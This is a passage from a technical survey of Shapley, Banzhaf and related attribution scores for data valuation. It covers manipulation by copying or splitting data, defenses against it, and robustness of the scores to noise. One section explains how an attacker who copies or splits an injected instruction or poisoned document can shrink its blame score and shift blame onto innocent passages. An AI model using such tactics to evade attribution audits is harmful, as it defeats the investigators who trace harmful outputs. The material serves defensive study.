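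If the copied input has an effect only alongside another input, arriving early is worth less, and copying reduces its total credit. In the height prompt, adding the copy B lowers the Shapley total for A's sentence from 1/2 to 1/3.

The raw Banzhaf total is easy to derive for any number of copies. A given copy makes a difference only if the k others are all absent, which has probability 1/2^k. When they are absent, the copy contributes exactly what i contributed in the original game. Each copy therefore scores i's old value divided by 2^k, and there are k + 1 of them:

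total after k copies = (k + 1)/2^k × Banzhaf(i)

One copy leaves the total unchanged, two reduce it to 3/4 of its original value, and three reduce it to 1/2. This calculation doesn't require a submodular game. Under leave-one-out, even one copy reduces the total to zero.

For a weighted Banzhaf value, the corresponding factor is (k + 1) × (1 − p)^k. One copy multiplies a player's total by 2(1 − p), an increase if p is below 1/2. In the game with X and Y, splitting in two multiplied the total by 2p, an increase if p is above 1/2. Only the raw Banzhaf value, with p = 1/2, rewards neither copying nor splitting when a player goes from one identity to two.

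Han and colleagues also give a test for any semivalue. For every number of copies and every size s, copying must not increase the total weight on coalitions of at most s other original players. A semivalue passes exactly when it never rewards copying in any submodular game. They use the test to design a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the Shapley weights on coalitions that contain fewer than about half of the other players. In the three-player example, i scores 3/2 without copying, while i and its copy together score 4/3. This rule does not satisfy efficiency or the dummy axiom. With three players, someone who adds 6 to every coalition scores only 5.

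Slightly altered copies gain little more than exact ones. If an altered copy adds as much as the original to any coalition without another copy, but at most ε to a coalition that already contains one, the alterations add at most (k + 1) × ε to the total.

The guarantee for the raw Banzhaf value does not extend to the normalized index. In the television prompt, the honest passage and the injected instruction each have a raw score of 1/2. If someone copies the instruction, each of the three passages scores 1/4. The two copies still total 1/2, but the honest passage's score has halved, so the copies' share of the sum rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Their combined Shapley value also rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

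Han and colleagues tested copying on a forest-cover dataset and two image datasets, with three to five honest players and one copier. They trained neural networks on the players' combined data and measured the copier's share of the total score. Under the Shapley value, this share rose with each copy in every setting, while the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values were resistant to copying. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it uses a single difference between two randomly trained models. The theorem about Banzhaf values covers raw values, not shares, so the Banzhaf result may depend on the particular datasets.

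Burnat and Davidson compared the rules on their artificial task, in which a gain of 1 means that the manipulation changed nothing:

| | Splitting into three accounts | Exact copies under extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Beta Shapley, Beta(2, 2) | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.35 |

The leave-one-out figures have standard errors of about 0.4, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. In the other results, as in the theory, a provider gains from both tactics under the Shapley value, but under the raw Banzhaf value it loses from them once it has more than two identities.

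A person can also copy someone else's data. Lee and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out do not protect against "pure infringers", who contribute nothing of their own. Under the raw Banzhaf value, an exact copy takes half of the original owner's score. Under leave-one-out, the copier earns nothing but reduces the owner's score to zero, which a competitor might find worthwhile.

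### When a high score means blame

So far, a higher score has been better for the owner. When an investigator traces a harmful output, the score measures responsibility, and whoever planted the cause wants it to be low. Researchers use the same formulas to assign credit and blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and efficiency ensures that their shares add up to the total. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) considers both Shapley and Banzhaf as blame rules, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures degrees of responsibility with the Shapley value.

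Han and colleagues call a rule robust if copying never raises the copier's total. That is the right requirement for payments. For blame, copying should never lower the total, because otherwise a culprit could reduce its score by copying itself.

The table below gives each input's score when a harmful output has m equally important causes. In one case, the causes are identical and any one of them is enough to produce the output. In the other, an attacker has split an instruction into m parts, and all of them must be present to produce the output.

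| | m copies, any one enough | m parts, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/m | 1/m |
| Egalitarian least core | 1/m | 1/m |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 1/2^(m−1) | 1/2^(m−1) |
| Leave-one-out, for m ≥ 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the first column, as in the television example, equal shares are the only least-core scores.

With ten copies, each scores 0.1 under Shapley and the least core, about 0.002 under Banzhaf and 0 under leave-one-out. An irrelevant passage also scores 0. If random variation in the measurements is around 0.01, the investigator can still use Shapley values to find the copies, but not Banzhaf values. Summing the ten scores doesn't help much under Banzhaf, because the total is only about 0.02, compared with 1 under Shapley.

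Leave-one-out is the best of the four at exposing a divided instruction and the worst at exposing a copied one.

The Shapley value also loses its advantage if the copied passage works only together with another passage. Suppose an attacker inserts m copies of a passage that has an effect only when an innocent passage C is also present. A copy gets credit only if C arrives before all the copies, so their Shapley total is 1/(m + 1) and C scores m/(m + 1). With one copy, the attacker and C share the blame equally, but with nine, C receives 90 percent of it, so copying can shift blame onto a passage that someone else wrote. The nine copies' Banzhaf total is about 0.02, and leave-one-out and the core assign all the blame to C.

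The factor (k + 1)/2^k, which removes the incentive to copy useful data, also shrinks the penalty for harmful data, so a provider of harmful data can gain by copying it. For example, if a provider's data lower accuracy and have a raw Banzhaf value of −4, adding three copies that do no additional harm brings the total to −2.

An investigator who finds all the copies can treat them as one player and delete them together. If they are the only causes, the merged player scores 1 under every concept in the table. But if the investigator misses one paraphrase, there are two players that can each produce the output. Leave-one-out then gives both a score of 0 again, while Shapley, Banzhaf and the least core give each 1/2. Averaging is therefore useful even after grouping, because the search may have missed a copy.

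### Scoring clusters instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson's remedy for false names changes the players and keeps the averaging rule. Their quotient semivalues take four steps:

1. A program links submitted items that appear to be the same, using evidence such as matching files, similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content) or source records. Items that are connected through any chain of links form a cluster.
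2. Each cluster supplies a standard set of training items, for example one item in place of several exact duplicates.
3. The valuator computes a semivalue with the clusters as players.
4. A further rule divides each cluster's score among the accounts that contributed to it.

Burnat and Davidson prove that the method keeps the manipulator's total exactly the same, for any semivalue and any value function, if two conditions hold. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their standard training items unchanged, and the division rule must give the manipulator the same combined share of every cluster as before.

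When the conditions fail, the change in the total is at most the sum of four terms. These are the extra share the manipulator gains within existing clusters, the value of copies that fall into new clusters, the change in the existing clusters' scores, and the error in estimating the scores. The bound requires a one-to-one match between the manipulator's original clusters and some of its later ones, so it does not cover attacks that merge several original clusters.

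On the artificial task, clustering reduced the gain from copies under the Shapley value from 1.74 to 0.96, slightly below the honest level. It worked equally well for exact and slightly altered copies. When providers split their data without copying, the gain remained 1.61, because the parts share no items for the program to link. Only a version that knew the true owner of every account reduced this gain to 1.00.

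Tests on real images and news articles show that it can be hard to choose the evidence for linking items. The program linked two items if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) exceeded a threshold. On images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, thresholds of 0.90 and above prevented any gain. On AG News articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below worked, but at 0.95 the gain was 1.78, about the same as the 1.72 without clustering.

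A strict similarity threshold missed the altered articles because text embeddings had a much smaller norm than image embeddings. The attackers altered their copies by adding random noise of a fixed size. The image embeddings had a norm of about 28, so the noise hardly changed their direction, and altered copies had similarities of about 0.9998 to the originals. The text embeddings had a norm of 1, and the same noise reduced the similarity to about 0.92.

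A threshold that is too low links honest providers, even those with dissimilar datasets, because a chain of moderately similar items can connect them. Burnat and Davidson simulated such chains to predict a workable range of thresholds before running an attack. For STL-10, an image dataset they had not used to develop the method, they predicted 0.78 to 1.00. The attack's gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 upward, as predicted. However, the gain was also 1.00 under the ordinary Shapley value, so clustering could only do harm on this dataset. IMDB film reviews provide better evidence of a benefit. There, the gain fell from 1.90 to 1.01 at thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90, although Burnat and Davidson had used these reviews to calibrate their method.

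False links can leave honest providers worse off than no defense. In one test, the program linked accounts correctly by owner, except that it also linked unrelated providers with a probability of 40 percent. The gain from altered copies was 2.46, compared with 1.71 without clustering. This happened because the division rule gave every account in a cluster an equal share. If an error merges two honest providers with one account each, each gets half of the cluster's share, but if one of them has three accounts, that provider gets three quarters.

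Dividing a cluster according to the number of distinct items each account contributed reduced this problem, with a gain of 1.38 instead of 1.80 at a false-link rate of 20 percent. The rule needs a fixed way to decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted. Ownership can't be determined from the submissions alone, because one person with two accounts looks the same as two people who independently submitted the same file. Equal division requires that each cluster have a single owner, or at least that a manipulator cannot increase the number of accounts in a shared cluster. Dividing by true ownership requires reliable ownership records.

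Burnat and Davidson's method protects the payments, but it may mislead an audit of an existing model because v is the performance of a model trained on the standardized clusters. If the existing model learned from 100 copies of a poisoned document, a cluster that supplies only one copy may seem harmless. An investigator should instead keep all the copies in the cluster and measure the effect of removing them together.

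### Adding up the scores of single records

Lee and colleagues address splitting without trying to identify account owners. They compute a Shapley value for every record and score each provider by adding up the values of its records. In the earlier example with gains of 12, 18 and 21 points, each record scores 7, so X receives a total of 14 for its two records whether it uses one account or two.

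The Faithful Group Shapley value scores a group by the sum of its records' Shapley values. It is named after faithfulness, an axiom added to group versions of Shapley's four, which requires a group's score to stay the same when other people's records are regrouped. Only this sum satisfies all five axioms. If every record is its own group, the four original axioms give each record its Shapley value. If one provider's records are then combined while all the others stay separate, the other records keep their scores by faithfulness, so by efficiency the combined group must receive exactly the total its members received before.

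Valuing each record separately and paying owners the sum for their records removes the gain from splitting. In the game where X owns two indispensable records and Y owns one, X receives 2/3 whether or not it splits, rather than the 1/2 it would get as a single player. Whether that is fair depends on whether a record is a meaningful unit. A provider who could cut one document into three records would again have an incentive to split.

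In a test on copyright payments, Lee and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands. They measured how strongly each brand's logos affected the probability of generated images. With whole groups as players, splitting the Google logos and the Sprite logos each into sets of 20 and 10 substantially raised those brands' shares of the royalties. When the model was asked for a Vodafone logo, both brands then received more than Vodafone. Under the faithful version, the shares stayed stable.

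Regrouping can also distort an analysis when nobody has created false accounts. Lee and colleagues divided the records of 442 diabetes patients into groups in seven ways, using sex, age and body mass index. When they treated the groups as players, each of three age categories ranked first under at least one division. When they summed the scores of individual records instead, the youngest category always ranked first. Someone valuing the data in bad faith could therefore treat groups as players and choose the division that gave the ranking they wanted.

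Using the faithful version requires knowing which records belong to the person receiving the score, but not whether several accounts have the same owner. It does not protect against copying, since each new copy is another record with a Shapley value. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and describe a general defense against both tactics as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson propose combining the methods by clustering copies and then adding up the clusters' Shapley values. This works if each cluster has one owner and the clustering is accurate.

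### Letting the original arrive first

Someone who knows which input is the original can keep the copies as separate players but restrict the arrival orders. In the height example, if B is a copy of A, then A must enter before B. The three remaining orders are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. Passage B never makes a difference and scores 0. A makes a difference only in the last order and scores 1/3, while C makes a difference in the other two and scores 2/3. The ordinary Shapley value gave A and B 1/6 each.

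The restriction takes all credit from the copy, but A still scores less than the 1/2 it had before the copy existed. With B tied to A, the remaining orders put C before A only a third of the time. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, offer a way to correct this. Their method combines strict rules about who precedes whom with a weight for each player, and a larger weight makes a player tend to arrive later. If B's weight is λ and the other weights are 1, A's score is:

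λ / (1 + 2λ)

This is 1/3 for equal weights and approaches 1/2 as λ grows. When λ is large, B almost always arrives last, so A and C share the credit as though B did not exist.

Two studies have tested restricted orders on data with a known history. In one, *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), the original owners' share under the Shapley value fell to one half after one group submitted exact copies of their data, and to one third after a second group submitted copies too. Valuing the groups in the order in which they produced their data gave the copies zero value and left the original owners' share unchanged.

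Lee and colleagues used a more complicated market of eight providers, each with 100 labeled images. One owned the originals and five sold altered or AI-generated versions. A copier resold existing images, and a poisoner resold them with random labels. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much credit. With the correct order of arrival, the copier's score could become negative, so these copies violated Han and colleagues' assumption that copies have no effect. Repeating some training images can worsen a classifier's predictions.

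This remedy requires the most information about provenance. The valuator must know that two items match and which came first, and must judge trust or risk to set any weights. If the copier convinces the valuator that B is the original, B scores 1/3 and A scores 0. Burnat and Davidson note that the method does not check the reported history, and they prefer clustering when nobody can establish who copied whom.

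Lee and colleagues recommend changing one precedence rule at a time to see which rules matter. When they did this for 12 personal characteristics that a model used to predict income, most changes moved the scores by less than 5 percent overall, but a few had much larger effects. An auditor could use this test to decide which claims about origin to verify first.

A later extension, *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026), allows for doubt by making orders that violate a precedence rule less likely instead of impossible. If orders with B before A have one third the probability of the others, A scores 1/4 and B scores 1/12. The extension also accepts contradictory evidence, such as reports that A precedes B, B precedes C and C precedes A. The data do not determine how severely to penalize a violation. Lee and colleagues regard this as the evaluator's preference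 and recommend reporting the scores for a range of penalties. In a dispute over who copied whom, reporting scores for only one penalty could hide the fact that the choice of penalty decided the result.

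## Theorems on noisy scores and the cost of estimation

The results on splitting and copying treat v(S) as a known, fixed number. In practice, measuring the same coalition twice may give two different numbers. Training a neural network usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data can differ in accuracy. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it is right 70 percent of the time and v records a single run as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.46.

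Wang and Jia define v(S) as the average result over all this randomness. Repeating the measurement can approximate that average, but 100 runs per coalition only reduce the standard deviation to 0.046, and when attributing to training data, each run requires training another model. Measuring the probability that a language model assigns to a fixed text largely avoids the problem, because a single run gives the probability directly. Otherwise, noise in v makes the scores noisy too, more so for some concepts than for others.

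### The safety margin

Wang and Jia asked how much someone would have to disturb v to reverse the ranking of two players. If the players are nearly equal, any small disturbance will do, so the question only makes sense for pairs with a clear difference. For players i and j and each number s from 0 to n − 2, take the average over all coalitions S of s other players of:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

The pair is τ-distinguishable if this average is at least τ for every s. A disturbance is a list of errors, one for each of the 2^n coalitions, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares. The safety margin is the size of the smallest disturbance that can make the two scores tie or change order, in the least favorable game where the pair is τ-distinguishable.

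Wang and Jia proved that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than the raw Banzhaf value. Their formulas are:

- Banzhaf: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1)
- Shapley: τ × (n − 1) / √(Σ_s 1/C(n − 2, s)), with s running from 0 to n − 2
- leave-one-out: τ

A semivalue multiplies the error in each coalition's score by that coalition's weight. Errors of a limited total size therefore do the most damage when they fall on the coalitions with the largest weights, and equal weights ensure that no coalition is more sensitive to error than another. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that weights with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal.

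Ten players form 1,024 coalitions, so dividing a margin by √1,024 = 32 gives the root-mean-square change per coalition. The table also includes a weighted Banzhaf value, calculated from the same general formula.

| | Published margin | Published margin ÷ 32 | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf value | 16τ | 0.50τ | 11.3τ |
| Weighted Banzhaf value, p = 0.75 | 6.55τ | 0.20τ | 4.63τ |
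| Shapley value | 5.84τ | 0.18τ | 4.13τ |
| Leave-one-out | τ | 0.03τ | 0.71τ |

The last column corrects a mistake in the proof, which counts one coalition for each S although the errors affect both S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}. All the published margins are therefore too large by a factor of √2, but their order is unchanged. Under leave-one-out, for example, the scores of i and j differ by v(N ∖ {j}) − v(N ∖ {i}). If this difference is τ, lowering the first value by τ/2 and raising the second by τ/2 produces a tie with a disturbance of size τ/√2.

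The corrected margins also apply to random noise. Suppose each coalition's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and i is ahead of j by exactly τ at every coalition size. The measured difference between their scores then has mean τ, and dividing the corrected margin by σ gives the number of standard deviations between that mean and zero. If σ is 4τ, the chance of a reversed ranking is about 0.2 percent under Banzhaf, 15 percent under Shapley and 43 percent under leave-one-out.

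With 100 players, the published margins are about 5.6 × 10^14 τ for Banzhaf and 70τ for Shapley. The gap is partly due to the units, because the number of coalitions also grows exponentially with the number of players. Per coalition, Banzhaf's published margin is 0.5τ for any number of players.

### How far the theorem reaches

If i is ahead of j at every coalition size, every semivalue ranks i above j when there is no noise. The theorem therefore covers only pairs on which the semivalues already agree. It does not cover X and Y in the game with four data providers, where Shapley and Banzhaf disagreed, because X is ahead of Y by 3 points when at most one of Z and W is present but behind by 7 when both are.

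The theorem also doesn't cover the height example. Passage C scores 1 higher than A when B is present, but without B neither passage produces the answer alone, so the difference is 0. The pair is therefore not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ, even though every concept considered so far ranks C above A.

Banzhaf's advantage also depends on measuring the disturbance over all coalitions together. Banzhaf offers no extra protection against someone who can change each coalition's value by up to c. Under every semivalue, the weights on the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) add up to one, so the largest possible shift in the difference between two scores is 2c. A pair with a gap of exactly τ can therefore change order once c exceeds τ/2.

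Wang and Jia chose a worst-case definition partly because the distribution of training noise is hard to derive. They found that the distribution of the test error has no tractable formula even for a one-parameter regression trained from a random starting point. They also wanted to cover software bugs, hardware faults and attacks. They acknowledge that a worst-case assumption may be too strong when the source of the noise is known.

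An analyst who knows that the noise is random can reduce it by repeating the measurements that most affect the ranking. Under Shapley with ten players, 84 percent of the squared size of the most damaging disturbance falls on four coalitions: i alone, j alone, everyone but i, and everyone but j. Across all pairs, only 20 coalitions contain a single player or leave out a single player. Measuring each of them ten times and the rest once takes 1,204 runs instead of 1,024. In the example with σ = 4τ, this lowers the chance of a reversed ranking under Shapley from 15 percent to about 2 percent.

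Size weights that alternate between two values, one for odd and one for even coalition sizes, can also match Banzhaf's margin. Wang and Jia dismiss such rules as unnatural. The consistency axiom gives a firmer reason to exclude them. It requires each coalition's weight to be at most the geometric mean of the weights one size below and one size above. With four or more players, alternating weights meet that condition only if they are all equal.

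### Noise that varies with the coalition

Li and Yu replied that a different semivalue can be more robust when the noise has a known structure. In their model, called Kronecker noise, each player has two random numbers, one for when the player is absent and one for when the player is present. These pairs are independent between players. The noise in v(S) is the product of one number from each player, chosen by whether that player is in S. The "absent" number has variance σ₁₁, the "present" number has variance σ₂₂, and their covariance is σ₁₂.

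Li and Yu call a semivalue most robust if it minimizes the worst-case entropy of the scores, a measure of how widely the whole list varies. They prove that if σ₁₂ is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue is a weighted Banzhaf value with:

p = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

With more than three players, it is the only one. If the two variances are equal, p is 1/2, which agrees with Wang and Jia.

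In one of Li and Yu's simulations, σ₁₁ is 1.5 and σ₂₂ is 0.5. If σ₁₂ is 0, the formula gives p = 1.5/2 = 0.75. Adding a member to a coalition then cuts the variance of v to a third, and the weighted Banzhaf value for p = 0.75 triples the coalition's weight. The weights are therefore inversely proportional to the variance, as in the usual method for combining measurements of unequal precision. If σ₁₂ were 0.25, p would rise to 0.83.

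With ten players and zero covariance, the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.024 for p = 0.75, 0.077 for both Banzhaf and leave-one-out, and 0.70 for Shapley. The Shapley figure is high because Shapley gives the noisy one-player coalitions a large weight. Leave-one-out uses only two values of v for this comparison, but both come from nearly full coalitions, which have little noise.

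Li and Yu's criterion depends only on the noise, not on how far apart the players' true scores are. In the height example, a p close to 1 gives both copies a score close to 0. If noise falls as coalitions grow, those scores may be very stable, but they are useless for finding the copies. Li and Yu note that a more robust semivalue is not necessarily better for valuing data.

They also fitted the model to real training noise, using two datasets with ten training examples each, small enough to measure every coalition. The resulting values of p were 0.526 and 0.534, so the best semivalue was almost the raw Banzhaf value. In tests on larger datasets, the p that gave the most stable ranking varied widely. An auditor who wants to adapt p to the noise should estimate the noise and fix p before computing any scores.

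### Random orders and reused coalitions

With more than about 20 players, measuring every coalition is rarely feasible, so analysts estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions. Permutation sampling, the standard method for Shapley values, draws random arrival orders, measures v after each arrival and averages each player's marginal contributions. Each order takes about n measurements and gives every player only one marginal contribution.

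Wang and Jia's method for estimating the raw Banzhaf value uses every measurement of v to estimate every player's score. It samples many coalitions, including each player with probability 1/2, and measures v for each coalition. A player's estimated score is the average of v over the sampled coalitions that contain the player, minus the average over those that don't.

Suppose the sample for the height example consists of {A, C}, {B}, {A, B, C} and {C}, with values 1, 0, 1 and 0. Passage C's estimate is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, A's is 1 − 0 = 1 and B's is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. The true values for C, A and B are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so four coalitions are far too few for accurate estimates, but they still give an estimate for all three passages.

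The table shows how the number of measurements grows, up to constant factors, when v lies between 0 and 1 and the error may exceed ε with probability δ.

| | Error of at most ε in every score | Error of at most ε in the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, permutation sampling | (n/ε²) × log(n/δ) | (n²/ε²) × log(n/δ) |
| Banzhaf, reused coalitions | (1/ε²) × log(n/δ) | (n/ε²) × log(n/δ) |

The error in the whole list of scores is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores. To keep the error in every score to at most 0.05 for 1,000 players, with a 5 percent risk of failure, the worst-case bounds require about 8.5 million measurements with permutation sampling and 150,000 with reused coalitions.

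These bounds exaggerate the difference for many datasets, because they assume that a single player can change v by as much as 1. If no player changes v by more than 0.01, the bound for permutation sampling falls by a factor of 10,000. Noise limits this reduction, because each measured marginal contribution contains the errors of two measurements.

Wang and Jia point out that comparisons of stability depend on the estimator as well as the concept. For 2,000 images, they allowed 50,000 measurements per concept. That is enough for only about 25 arrival orders, so each Shapley score averaged about 25 noisy marginal contributions, while each Banzhaf score used all 50,000 measurements.

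They also proved that any method of estimating Banzhaf values needs at least on the order of 1/ε measurements. Their argument uses a player who makes a difference in only a fraction 2ε of coalitions. Until the analyst measures one of those coalitions, this player looks the same as one who never makes a difference.

### Whether only Banzhaf allows full reuse

Li and Yu extended efficient reuse to weighted Banzhaf values, although Wang and Jia had described it as unique to the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia's own proof allows the extension. It shows that if coalitions can be drawn so that a semivalue equals the average of v with the player minus the average without, the coalition weights must form a geometric series, changing by the same factor with each additional member. Wang and Jia wrote that Banzhaf was the only known data valuation method with this property.

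Weighted Banzhaf values have it too. The factor is p/(1 − p), which is 1 for the raw Banzhaf value and 3 for p = 0.75. Li and Yu include each player with probability p instead of 1/2 and leave the rest of the method unchanged. For fixed p, the number of measurements grows as in the last row of the table. The constant becomes large near p = 0 or 1 because one of the two averages uses few coalitions. At p = 0.95, only one in 20 sampled coalitions lacks a given player.

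Shapley's weights do not form a geometric series. With ten players, a single coalition has a weight of 1/10 if it contains no other players, 1/90 if it contains one and 1/360 if it contains two, so the ratio between successive weights changes from 1/9 to 1/4. An analyst therefore cannot use the plain difference of averages, but can still reuse every coalition by multiplying v by a coefficient that depends on the coalition's size. Wang and Jia found this method numerically unstable when coin tosses select the coalitions. Almost all the selected coalitions then contain about half the players, while much of Shapley's weight falls on very small and very large coalitions.

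Drawing coalitions differently removes the instability. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* analyzes a method that first draws a size s from 0 to n, with equal probability, and then a random coalition of that size. It multiplies v by (n + 1)/s for each member and by −(n + 1)/(n − s) for each nonmember, and averages the results. In the height example, passage A gets a coefficient of 2 from {A, C}, −4 from {B, C} and 4/3 from {A, B, C}. These coalitions have probabilities of 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so A's expected score is:

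2/12 − 4/12 + 1/3 = 1/6

This is A's Shapley value. The variance of the estimate after m measurements is at most proportional to (log n)/m, so the gap between estimating Shapley and Banzhaf values falls from a factor of n, under permutation sampling, to a factor of log n.

### Scores from a linear fit

Regression also reuses every measurement, because a least-squares fit of a constant plus one number per player yields the raw Banzhaf values when all coalitions have equal weight. Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman connected such fits with the Banzhaf value in 1992, but according to *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), they covered only games in which v is 0 or 1 and never falls when a player joins. *Kernel Banzhaf* extends the result to all games and estimates the scores by fitting a small sample of coalitions.

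Because coin tosses decide which players are present, each player's presence is independent of the others' over all coalitions. Each player's coefficient in the fit is therefore the average of v with the player minus the average without. In a finite sample, passage A may by chance appear mostly alongside C, and the difference of averages would then credit A with some of C's effect, whereas a regression can separate the two.

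A fit with different weights gives Shapley values. KernelSHAP, a widely used method for scoring input features, requires the fit to be exact for the empty and the full coalition, and gives every other coalition of s players the weight:

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

With ten players, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. With three players, all six remaining coalitions have equal weight, so the height example shows the effect of the exactness requirement alone. If A and B each score a, C must score 1 − 2a to make the total 1, and the sum of squared errors is 12a² − 4a + 1. This is smallest at a = 1/6, which gives the Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Without the requirement, the fit gives the Banzhaf values of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4.

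The same regression software can therefore produce either Shapley or Banzhaf values. Anyone who publishes scores from a linear fit needs to state how they sampled and weighted the coalitions, and whether they forced the fit to be exact for the empty and full coalitions.

### What the newer estimators change

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a method that works for all the common semivalues. Like the method with uniform sizes, it draws a size and then a coalition, but it adapts the probabilities of the sizes to the semivalue. If v never exceeds C in absolute value, the number of measurements that guarantees an error of at most ε in the whole list is:

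(4 × n × D × C² / ε²) × log(2/δ)

Earlier bounds included log(n/δ) because they controlled each player's error separately. Li and colleagues bound the error of the whole list of scores at once, which removes n from the logarithm.

Only D depends on the semivalue. As the number of players grows, D approaches π² ≈ 9.9 for Shapley, 4 for the raw Banzhaf value and 1/(p(1 − p)) for a weighted Banzhaf value. Shapley therefore needs about 2.5 times as many measurements as Banzhaf for the same error. A weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.9 has a D of 11.1, so it needs slightly more measurements than Shapley.

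The safety margin compares exact scores computed from all 2^n coalitions, each with its own error. If an analyst can make only m noisy measurements and samples coalitions in the best way for each concept, the standard deviation due to independent noise is about π/2 ≈ 1.6 times as large for Shapley scores as for Banzhaf scores, regardless of the number of players. The exponential gap disappears because the analyst measures more of the coalitions on which Shapley scores depend most.

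Removing a predictable part of v can reduce the number of measurements needed far more than changing the concept. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 give or take 0.02 for nearly every sampled coalition. The error of the basic reuse method depends on the average of v², which is about 0.81. Subtracting 0.90 from every measurement changes no player's true score and reduces this average to 0.0004, so the same precision takes about 2,000 times fewer measurements. Wang and Jia's difference of averages doesn't need this subtraction, because a constant cancels out.

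Several of the new methods subtract a fitted approximation of v instead of a constant. They compute the approximation's scores exactly and use sampling only for the difference between v and the approximation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* uses ensembles of decision trees as approximations. The trees' scores alone can be biased, but the sampled correction makes the estimate exact once the analyst has measured every coalition.

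Liu and colleagues show that the error of both averaging and regression methods depends mainly on how coalitions are sampled and which approximation of v the method explicitly or implicitly uses. Their own estimator spends 20 percent of its measurements on a pilot sample to find where the approximation fails, then samples those kinds of coalitions more often. In an artificial game with 40 players, it had the lowest average error for the Shapley value and two Beta Shapley values. It was competitive but not always best for weighted Banzhaf values, including the raw Banzhaf value.

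In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on real data, the players were the 50 US states, and v measured how well a model trained on some states' census records predicted incomes in Pennsylvania. The new estimator had the lowest error over most of the tested range, which went up to 10,000 measurements. The true Shapley values were unknown, so they compared the estimates with a reference estimate based on 200,000 measurements.

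The same estimation error can matter more for one concept than for another, because their scores can differ in scale. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) finds that a data provider's Shapley value shrinks like (log n)/n as the number of providers n grows, and evaluates estimators relative to that scale. With 1,000 providers, (log n)/n is about 0.007, so the error of 0.05 in the earlier calculation could be several times larger than the scores.

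Scores of this size arise, for example, if a provider's marginal contribution to a coalition of k − 1 others is c/k, where c measures the quality of its data. With 1,000 providers, its Shapley value is about 0.0075c and its raw Banzhaf value is 0.002c, because Banzhaf puts almost all its weight on coalitions of about 500. If measurement noise is the main source of error, Banzhaf then needs almost six times as many measurements as Shapley to separate two providers equally well, despite its smaller D. The safety margin cannot capture this reversal, because it assumes the same minimum gap τ at every coalition size.

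Wang and Jia found that the Banzhaf ranking of 500 handwritten digits settled faster than the Shapley ranking, but they estimated the Shapley values with two older methods, one of which was permutation sampling. A fair test for a particular audit would use a current estimator for each concept, with the same number of runs, and check how far the differences between players exceed the noise.

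## Data-valuation experiments with noisy training

The first experiments with real training noise showed a much larger gap between Shapley and Banzhaf than these calculations suggest. In 2023, Wang and Jia took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and mislabeled a tenth of them. They trained a small neural network on many subsets of the images and used its accuracy on other images as v. For 20 of the images, including five mislabeled ones, they calculated each concept's scores five times, changing only the networks' random seeds.

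Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones, measured agreement among the five rankings. The mean correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the raw Banzhaf value. With 20 images and five rounds, unrelated rankings typically give a mean about 0.07 away from zero, so neither leave-one-out nor Shapley did detectably better than chance. Both methods did little better on the rest of the dataset. Fewer than 10 percent of the images in the top half of either ranking stayed there in all five rounds, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

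### How much of the gap comes from the estimator

Each concept had a budget of 50,000 measurements per round, but permutation sampling for Shapley used them far less efficiently than the reuse method for Banzhaf. The table shows the resulting noise in one image's score if each measurement of v has independent noise with standard deviation σ.

| | Measurements behind one image's score | Noise in the score | Mean rank correlation |
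|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | about 25 runs without the image | 0.20σ | 0.001 |
| Shapley value | about 25 marginal contributions | 0.28σ | 0.038 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | all 50,000 | 0.009σ | 0.856 |

(The leave-one-out figure ignores noise in v(N), which shifts every score equally and so cannot change the ranking.)

A Shapley score was therefore about 30 times as noisy as a Banzhaf score. With the best sampling for each concept, the ratio would be only about 1.6. The correlation of 0.038 reflects permutation sampling on this budget more than the Shapley value itself, although Wang and Jia say they used the best estimator known for each concept.

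Two features of the design also make stability easier to achieve. All five rounds used the same coalitions, so any error from an unlucky choice of coalitions recurred in every round and counted as agreement. Five of the 20 images had wrong labels, a rate of 25% compared with 10% in the whole dataset, and two rankings that agreed only on putting those five last would have an expected correlation of 0.56.

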